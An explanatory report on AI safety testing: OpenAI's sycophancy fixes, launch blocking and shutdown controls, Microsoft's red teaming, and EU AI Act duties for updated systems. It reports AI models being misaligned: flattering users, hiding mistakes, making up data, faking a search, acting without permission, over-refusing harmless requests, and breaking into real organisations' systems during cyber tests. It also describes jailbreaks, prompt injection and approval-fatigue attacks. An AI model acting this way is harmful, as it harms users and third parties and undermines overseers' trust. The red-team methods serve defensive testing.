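OpenAI later reported that the share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*. In early measurements of real use, the share fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, the company had reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The company also added tests, including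 one for emotional reliance.

OpenAI took these measurements itself, and the results depend on what its graders count as sycophantic. Some users still find the flattery as bad as ever, but a reporter's five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* did not match their impression.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI has also developed a way to test a new model on ordinary conversations before release, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers repeat the measurement on real traffic to check their forecast.

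The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Where the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of comparable cases. OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results, the method's estimates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

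One forecast was too low by a factor of about 21. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test setup and the live system.

The replay method addresses part of what went wrong in April 2025, because it tests a model on requests that people really make. But it generates only the next answer, so it may miss effects that build up as a user and the model respond to each other. The ChatGPT forecasts also exclude business accounts and traffic from companies that connect their own products to OpenAI's models, so those companies cannot assume that the predicted rates apply to their customers. A company could, however, replay its own past conversations if its customers' privacy terms allow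 it.

Williams and colleagues also found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more over the life of one release than between successive releases. Changes to system prompts and other adjustments may explain some of this variation, but it is still a good reason to keep measuring after launch.

### Launches blocked and faster shutdowns

The clearest evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise about blocking launches came in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor but worse in two other ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. As in April 2025, an improvement that users might have welcomed came with worse behaviour,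 but this time the company held the model back.

That month OpenAI also disclosed six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data, and explained how it would report such incidents in future (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Such reports give customers some of the information they lacked in 2025, although the provider still decides what counts as an incident.

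OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. They include alignment tests, close monitoring and controls that can block a model's actions or release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The April 2025 rollback took far longer, at 24 hours, but it was a harder task than halting a research model because hundreds of millions of people need a working replacement when OpenAI withdraws a version of ChatGPT.

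## Microsoft's AI red team: adversarial testing of products that keep changing

OpenAI's release tests missed ChatGPT's sycophancy because none of them measured it. A red team looks for problems that a company's standard tests do not cover. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes its early years. The team began by looking for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. According to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), the attacks the team had developed no longer worked when GPT-4 arrived, and it had to rebuild its tools.

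By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 test projects, which it calls operations, on over 100 products. It ran more than 100 operations in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. The company also carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. The red team evidently tests a small share of what Microsoft releases, although these periods overlap only partly and one operation can cover several products. For the rest, Microsoft relies on product teams' own assessments and on central automated measurements.

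The team includes security experts, a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in biological weapons. Over the past year Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on subjects such as chemical weapons. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that no internal team has all the languages and expertise it needs. In July 2026 the company announced gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The labs can spend the money on any safety research they choose, so Microsoft is separately recruiting a network of specialists to test its products.

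### How red teaming differs from other tests

| | Benchmark | Conventional security test | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How does the model score on a fixed set of tasks? | Can an attacker break into the software? | How could the whole system cause harm, with or without an attacker? |
| Typical result | A score for comparing models | A flaw that engineers can reproduce | A failure that may appear only in some runs |
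| Main weakness | Omits harms that nobody has written tasks for | Misses harmful output from software that works as designed | Depends on the testers' skill and gives no standard score |

Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they measure harms that people already recognise. Microsoft's red team connected a persuasive language model to speech software to test whether the model could run a scam by itself, and built a working demonstration. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that findings of this kind can later become benchmarks.

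Some of the red team's operations imitate ordinary users rather than the attackers that a conventional security test usually assumes. In one, testers played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's sex. They generated 50 images for each request and recorded by hand whether each person was drawn as a man or a woman.

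The team also looks for ordinary software flaws. One AI video service used an outdated component that could have let attackers reach Microsoft's internal systems. The flaw was outside the model, so testing only the model would not have revealed it. Engineers fixed it by updating and isolating the component.

### One exercise from start to finish

The team's work on Phi-3, a family of small language models that Microsoft released in April 2024, is old but unusually well documented. *PyRIT*, by Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), reports that the team spent six weeks preparing and running the tests. It worked independently of the developers who trained the models to be safe.

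The red team tested the models themselves, without any product built around them, and worked in English because the developers had not trained Phi-3 for other languages. The tests covered 15 categories of harm, including hate speech, election information and help with cyberattacks. The team imagined a low-skilled attacker, who simply asks for harmful content, and an intermediate one, who uses well-known tricks to get around the safeguards. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what expert attackers could do with months of work.

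For each attacker, the team tried both single requests and conversations of several turns. Software generated and sent most of the requests, more than a thousand in all, but people carried out the intermediate attacker's longer conversations. A language model then scored the answers using separate instructions for each harm, and the testers checked its scores and corrected mistakes.

The red team reported the weaknesses to the developers and compared Phi-3 with similar models from other companies. The developers made new training examples to address the findings, retrained the models, ran benchmarks, and returned the best candidates to the red team. They repeated this "break-fix" cycle several times. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), harmful answers to a set of the red team's prompts fell by 75% on average.

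That figure probably overstates the protection against new attacks, because the developers chose training data to fix what the red team found. Making a model safer can also make it less useful. On a public test, the finished Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of unsafe requests but also 26.4% of harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the unsafe requests and 2.4% of the harmless ones. A retest therefore has to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

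In August 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3.5, which could handle more languages, and the red team ran a new operation. Fluent speakers tested the larger of the two new models by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. In all four languages, the model usually refused direct requests for harmful content but produced it when testers used role-play over several messages.

### What PyRIT automates

PyRIT, the software used for Phi-3, is a free toolkit that Microsoft publishes for other organisations too. It has six components:

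- **Datasets** hold requests and templates for testers to start from.
- **Converters** rewrite a request, for example by rephrasing it, translating it or turning it into an image.
- **Targets** connect the toolkit to the system under test.
- **Scorers** judge whether an answer is harmful or a refusal.
- **Memory** stores every request and answer, in both original and converted form.
- **Orchestrators** combine the other components into an attack.

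An orchestrator can also have a second language model run the conversation, adapting each message to the previous reply. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password. The toolkit extracted the passwords for the first four of ten levels. The chatbot had no memory of earlier attempts, which gave the attacking model an advantage.

Automated scoring works well for simple judgments, such as whether a text contains explicit sexual content. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where only a specialist may know whether an answer is dangerous. Since then, Microsoft researchers have found significant problems with common red teaming metrics and with using language models as judges. A team that automates its scoring should have people check a sample, including answers the software marked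 as safe.

People also decide which harms matter and whether an answer would upset or mislead someone in a particular culture. Some of this work exposes them to disturbing material, so running a red team includes giving them time away from it and mental health support.

### Why a clean result expires

A red team's findings apply only to the version and configuration it tested, and new attack techniques can also make them obsolete.

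A more capable model can be easier to attack. Some disguised requests fail on a small model only because it cannot decode them, while a larger model may decode them and comply. When testing Phi-3, the red team found that the larger models followed instructions better, which makes a model more helpful but can also make it more likely to do what an attacker asks.

Giving an AI system new tools can make an existing weakness more dangerous. Suppose an AI office assistant summarises emails, and a stranger sends one containing hidden instructions. If the assistant can only write summaries, the worst result may be a misleading summary with a harmful link. If an update lets it send emails, the same instructions could make it leak confidential files. A test done before the update would then understate the risk, even though the model is no easier to fool.

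The description of a tool can change an agent's behaviour, because the agent reads it and may follow instructions in it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) therefore advises companies to use a fixed version of every outside tool description and watch for changes.

Reasonable triggers for new tests include:

- a new model version, including a suspected silent change by the vendor
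- a change to the system prompt, permissions or safeguards
- a new tool, data source or form of memory
- a new language or group of users
- a new attack technique or a serious incident, even at another company

A full exercise after every change would be impossible. The one for Phi-3 took six weeks, while Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. A company can rerun automated tests after each change and bring in human testers when there is a change in what the system can do, who uses it, or which attacks are known. It should also schedule some exercises for fixed dates, since it may not notice every change.

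### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 300 attempts, drawn at random from the ways people will use a system, and none produces a harmful result. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the chance of 300 harmless results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a rate just below that, which would mean nearly 10,000 harmful results in a million uses.

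For larger tests with no failures, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts:

| Attempts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These limits apply only if the system stays the same, the attempts are independent, and real use resembles the test. Attackers violate the last condition. Suppose only one phrasing in ten million gets past the safeguards. Random tests will almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users will rarely use it. But an attacker can study each refusal, search for that phrasing and publish it. Everyone who copies it may then succeed nearly every time, even though the 300 clean results were genuine.

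Persistence also helps attackers. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. No number of failed attacks can therefore prove that a model is safe from a determined attacker. They argue that the realistic goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. The effort skilled testers needed is a better guide to that cost than the number of attempts they made. If two experts could extract a customer's records in an afternoon before a repair, but failed after three weeks of trying once it was made, the repair has probably made the attack much more expensive.

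### Repeating attacks on AI agents

In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a free tool that turns red team findings into tests that run automatically whenever engineers change an agent. A test might give the agent a document containing planted instructions, then check which tools the agent used and what it changed. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), a failed test can block a change, and engineers can add a test when they add a new tool or data source. The product's engineers write and run the tests, so they don't have to wait for the red team.

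Because an agent can behave differently each time, RAMPART can repeat a test and require, for example, that the agent act safely in at least 80% of runs. The reliability of this test depends heavily on the number of runs. An agent that acts unsafely 30% of the time has a 38% chance of passing if it needs eight safe runs out of ten, but only about a 2% chance if it needs 80 out of 100. Even 80% is a low standard for an agent that can move money. If the agent acts safely in exactly 80% of attempts, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once.

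Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the red team, told CyberScoop in *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft's new red team combo AI agents* that the tool had cut the work of reproducing a flaw, finding variants, repairing them and retesting from a week to hours. Faster repairs are valuable, but neither the interview nor Microsoft's announcement reports how often attacks succeeded before and after the repairs, so they don't show how much safer the agents became. The 75% reduction for Phi-3 is a before-and-after figure, but it comes from tests of models answering requests, not of agents using tools.

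Automatic tests also cover only the attacks that someone has written into them. After a year of red teaming deployed agents, Microsoft added seven types of failure to its list in June 2026. Several involve a sequence of steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent might look up a customer, change the customer's bank details and issue a refund, which together can send money to a thief. Neither a test of the model alone nor a monitor that checked one step at a time would reveal this. Most of the systems the team tested could not analyse behaviour across a whole session.

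Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They sent users so many requests that people approved them without much thought, or split a harmful action into parts too small to need approval. In several operations, outside material led an agent to cause serious harm, such as leaking data, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft describes the frequency of these failures as "high" or "very high" but gives no counts, so its findings are better evidence of which failures can happen than of how often they do.

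### Tests that reached real systems

Adversarial tests can themselves cause harm. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Nine days earlier OpenAI had reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

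An outside partner had built all four tests. In each, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic described the results in September:

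| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
| Internal research model | It broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. |
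| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

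The incidents show how random and targeted tests differ. The first three came from six runs among roughly 141,000 that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of them. But when researchers recreated the Mythos 5 situation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so such behaviour was rare in the records largely because the situation was rare.

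Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed these behaviours in about 30% of runs. These are different models, so the comparison does not measure the effect of a particular repair. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

Anthropic had not foreseen misconduct this severe from its pre-release tests. None of them had combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the model's claims about a simulation. In Anthropic's trials, newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

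Anthropic has since added tests for this situation, strengthened its monitoring and test environments, and set requirements for partners that run models without safeguards. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 this access and the model took unauthorised actions. For such tests, staff need to define the permitted targets, watch the model as it works and be able to stop it immediately.

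The same risk exists on a smaller scale in ordinary companies. A red team that tests a refund agent on the live payment system may send real money to the wrong people. The team should use a copy of the system with invented customers. Technical controls should block the agent's access to the real system, because telling the agent that it is in a test does not block it.

### The charge of "security theater"

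In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed industry examples and the research literature and found basic disagreement about what red teaming is. They accept that companies can use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise calls it "far from a silver bullet".

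Because the term "red teaming" is vague, a company can claim to have red-teamed a chatbot after six weeks of expert work or after one afternoon of typing offensive questions. Specialists also use the term differently. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that, across 1,849 prompts, the leading model with freely downloadable weights gave prohibited help 44% of the time, and the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. The comparison is useful, but it is closer to what Microsoft's team would call a benchmark. A clear definition matters more now that EU law requires providers of some models to test them adversarially.

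Practitioners accept much of the criticism. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the work of securing AI will never be complete, and they list the lack of standard methods as an open problem. Siva Kumar argues for spending less time on philosophical debates and white papers and treating AI safety as engineering. This approach partly answers the charge of theatre, because a repeatable test that blocks a faulty update has a real effect, but the tests may still cover the wrong harms or score them incorrectly.

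Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. This separation helps the testers stay independent, but their work improves safety only if the product teams act on the findings. Customers who want to know whether a vendor's red teaming was serious can ask which version and tools it covered, who the testers were and how long they had, which weaknesses remain, and whether anyone repeated the attacks after the fixes.

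## The EU AI Act: legal duties after a system is on the market

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some testing and monitoring compulsory, whereas Microsoft decides for itself how often to attack its products and what to do about the results. The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk AI systems. These include AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring.

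The main duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date and postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. Companies are therefore still preparing for most of the duties described here.

Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that ranks applications for entry-level shop jobs, and retrains it every quarter on the past twelve months of applications. A retailer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. Schnurr (2026) works through a similar case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

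### The vendor's duties

Article 9 requires the vendor to manage risks for as long as the tool is in use. The vendor must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and update its analysis as monitoring data come in. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The Act does not specify numerical thresholds, so the vendor might, for example, require the tool to shortlist at least 80% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified, with the rates for men and women differing by no more than 3 percentage points.

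Under Article 15 the tool must stay accurate, robust and secure throughout its life, and the vendor must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Retraining complicates that declaration because each new version may perform differently. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) suggests adding an upper bound on the chance that a model falls short of a declared level. If 30 trial runs of the same training method all reached that level, the bound would be about 10%. The calculation and its conditions are the same as for a red team's failed attacks.

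Retraining can also create a feedback loop. Suppose the first version ranks people with career breaks too low. The retailer hires almost none of them, so the next training set contains little evidence that they do the job well, and the next version may rank them lower still. Article 15 requires providers of systems that "continue to learn" after release to reduce this risk as far as possible. The vendor could ask employers to interview a small random sample of low-ranked applicants to gather some of the missing evidence.

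The duty applies to systems that "continue to learn", and Article 43(4) uses the same phrase when it exempts planned changes from a new assessment. A vendor that retrains a tool in its own offices four times a year might argue that the tool does not "continue to learn", but it could hardly do so while relying on the exemption.

Article 12 requires the tool to log events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. A useful log would hold much the same records that a lender needs to explain an old refusal, and show whether a recruiter overrode the ranking. The vendor and the retailer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. An applicant who sues after eight months may find that both have deleted the record, unless another law required them to keep it.

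Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means the vendor must actively collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover the tool's interaction with other AI systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor improves a surgical risk score that feeds another vendor's ward alarm. The alarm may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The recruitment tool could also perform worse if a separate program that extracts text from CVs changed.

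Much of the data has to come from employers, because only they know whom they hired and how those people performed. Testing for ethnic bias also requires sensitive data that companies generally may not process. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict conditions, and the Omnibus extends the permission to deployers.

### The employer's duties

Article 26 requires the retailer to follow the vendor's instructions, put competent and properly trained people in charge of oversight, and monitor how the tool works. If the retailer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them.

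The retailer's monitoring is based on the vendor's instructions, so vague instructions lead to weak monitoring. An instruction to "watch for unusual results" would probably not lead anyone to compare shortlisting rates by age. A better instruction would name the rates to calculate, the number of applications needed, and the change that should prompt a call to the vendor.

Suppose the retailer compares the rates and finds that, since the April retraining, the tool has shortlisted 15% of qualified applicants over 50, down from 40%. If the retailer has reason to think the tool threatens fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform, without undue delay, the vendor and the national regulator that enforces the Act (the market surveillance authority).

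The fall could also be a serious incident, a category that includes breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 requires the vendor to report such an incident as soon as it has established a likely link to the tool, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

In discrimination cases it is hard to tell when the 15 days begin. A lower shortlisting rate may have an innocent explanation, and a court might take years to decide whether it was unlawful, so a cautious vendor would report its suspicion early. Before telling the authority, the vendor must not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. It should therefore keep an intact copy of the April version, even if it returns customers to the January one.

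### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to obtain from the retailer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the retailer based the decision on the tool's output and the decision significantly affected the applicant in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection right that the EU's top court interpreted in a credit case, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person had the final say.

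In a helpful reply, the retailer might say that the tool ranked the application 140th of 200, mainly because the applicant mentioned no experience with stock control, and that a recruiter read only the top 50. The applicant would then know that no person read the application, which a list of reasons alone would not reveal. Article 86 does not expressly require the retailer to say what would have changed the result. As with refused loans, the explanation has to describe the version of the tool that ranked the application, so the retailer may need records from the vendor.

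### When an update needs a new assessment

Before selling the tool, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. The vendor of a recruitment tool does this assessment itself. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after release that meets two conditions:

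- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
- The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats learning that the provider did not foresee and test as a possible reason for reassessment.

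This resembles the US change control plan for medical devices, but the US regulator must authorise that plan before the manufacturer can use it. A recruitment vendor writes and assesses its own plan, and an authority may see it only later, if at all. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A plan to "retrain on relevant staff data" could cover almost any update. The Act requires a detailed description but does not specify how narrow the limits must be.

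According to Schnurr, the European Commission's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers doing a new assessment skip new tests and documents for anything the modification does not affect.

### Three updates to the recruitment tool

**Routine retraining.** The vendor planned to retrain every quarter on the same kind of data, and documented the 80% minimum and the 3-point limit on the gap between men and women. The July version shortlists 82% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women, so the vendor can release it without a new assessment. The October version is better overall, shortlisting 86% of the men and 80% of the women, but its 6-point gap is outside the plan. The vendor can hold the update back, correct it, or assess whether the tool still complies.

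**A new data source.** The vendor adds attendance records from applicants' earlier jobs with the retailer. It did not plan this change, so the need for a new conformity assessment depends on whether the change affects compliance. *Update Opacity* (2026) treats new data sources as relevant to conformity because the Act regulates data quality, but concludes only that they may require a new assessment. One seems likely to be required here, because attendance records can reflect illness, disability or pregnancy and could introduce a kind of discrimination that the vendor never tested for. The case for a new assessment would be much weaker if the vendor added a second job board that supplies the same type of CV.

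**A new purpose.** The retailer begins using the tool to choose which employees to promote. Annex III lists promotion separately from recruitment, and Schnurr considers a move from one listed use to another to be substantial. This applies even if the code is unchanged, because the vendor assessed the tool for a different decision.

Schnurr also describes changes for which the answer is unclear:

| Change | Reason to call it substantial | Reason not to |
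|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, including managers | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs | The purpose is still recruitment |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and the cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor provided these settings and may have assessed their full range |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Accuracy changes significantly | The initial assessment may have covered such upgrades |

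The answer matters to the retailer because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must then give the deployer adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing, and can be fined for refusing. A retailer can reduce the risk of becoming the provider by asking the vendor which settings and uses the assessment covers, and staying within them.

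*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify changes by technique, treating new system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial and extensive fine-tuning as substantial. This rule is easy to apply but also easy to exploit. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a deployer might avoid a provider's duties by adjusting prompts instead of retraining a model, even when the effect is the same. The Act's definition depends on the effect of a change, which is a better test for adaptive systems because even a small prompt change can matter. For example, adding one line to Claude Code's prompt was enough to lower its measured performance.

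### Where guidance is missing

*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidance the Commission planned for 2026, including documents on substantial modification, incident reports and the duties of providers and deployers. Guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due on February 2, but the Commission delivered only a draft, in May, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. In June, Schnurr still described the guidance on substantial modification as forthcoming.

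It is unclear whether an improvement can "affect" compliance. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares the Act's definition with the one in EU machinery law, where an unplanned change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A change that only made a machine safer would not qualify. The AI Act's wording is broader, and a strict authority could apply it to the October version even if the vendor had narrowed the gap between men and women instead of widening it.

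Several small updates may together amount to a substantial modification, even if none does alone. Schnurr suggests checking for this periodically, similar to what the Bank of England expects for models that recalibrate themselves. He adds that regulators should weigh the check against the extra work it creates, and that routine updates should generally stay outside the regime. His proposals suit companies that update often, including some that supported the CERRE project, but the periodic check would also limit them.

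Until guidance arrives, providers have to decide for themselves which changes are relevant. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a list of questions that prompt them to define a relevant change, explain how they distinguish it from a minor one, and record the date, person responsible and justification for each change. These records would help an authority check a decision, but two providers could still treat the same update differently.

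### Which models need adversarial testing

The Act's explicit duty of adversarial testing, in Article 55, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct and document tests to find and reduce systemic risks. These are the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

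The Act does not explicitly require red teaming for high-risk systems, but their providers must test them against set thresholds, consider foreseeable misuse, and protect them against attacks such as corrupting the training data or designing inputs to mislead the model. Doing this properly would probably require some red teaming.

An applicant might, for example, hide white text on a white page telling the tool to rank the CV first. If the tool uses a language model, the model's developer may have tested thoroughly whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks, but probably hasn't tested this trick in this product, so the vendor has to.

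### What the Digital Omnibus changed

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties for Annex III systems | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| Main duties for AI in regulated products | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| Post-market monitoring plan | Binding template due by February 2, 2026 | Guidance with a voluntary template due by September 2, 2027 |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises | All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies |
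| Technical documentation in a simplified form | Small and medium-sized firms | Also small mid-caps |

The vendor must still have a monitoring plan and include it in its technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council argue that a voluntary template lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. If the Commission publishes the template on the last permitted day, recruitment vendors will have three months to use it before their main duties begin.

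The Act has a new category for small mid-caps, which Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* describes as companies with under 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. The maximum fine for most breaches of high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher of these figures, while small mid-caps now face the lower, as smaller firms already did. A small mid-cap vendor with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

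The relief mostly reduces paperwork and penalties. It does not exempt smaller vendors from keeping logs, monitoring their systems or reporting incidents. Under the Omnibus, simplified quality management must not lower the level of protection.

### Whether Articles 72 and 86 already apply

The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections classify high-risk systems and set out the main duties, including those in Articles 9, 12, 15 and 26. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in Chapter IX, so they kept the general start date of August 2, 2026.

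On the most natural reading, a rejected job applicant cannot yet rely on Article 86, though a court could disagree. The rule that classifies recruitment tools as high-risk is in a section postponed until December 2027. Article 111(2) also exempts systems placed on the market before that date, including every recruitment tool now on sale, unless their design changes significantly from then on. An applicant can still use the data protection right if software alone made the decision.

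The exemption could last much longer than the delay. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

It is unclear whether quarterly retraining would end the exemption. The original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Whether a modification is substantial depends on what the provider planned in its initial assessment, but an older tool may never have had one. A vendor could argue that retraining by the same method leaves the design unchanged. The safest way to keep the exemption would be to stop retraining, even if the model became less accurate as jobs and applicants changed.

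### The arguments over the delay

The case for the delay is that the EU's harmonised technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. Providers that follow the standards can presume that they comply. Without them, a provider would have had to guess what counted as adequate accuracy or logging, and perhaps rebuild its system when the standards arrived. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the 2026 date would raise costs without justification.

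The Commission had proposed linking the new dates to the availability of standards and guidance. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as Schnurr recounts. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but it may arrive before the standards do, which would recreate the original problem.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Omnibus. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time.

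Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to a different part of the law, which moved machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into machinery law. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show why. A rejected job applicant would also have no record of the reason if the employer kept no log, though the situation is less dangerous.

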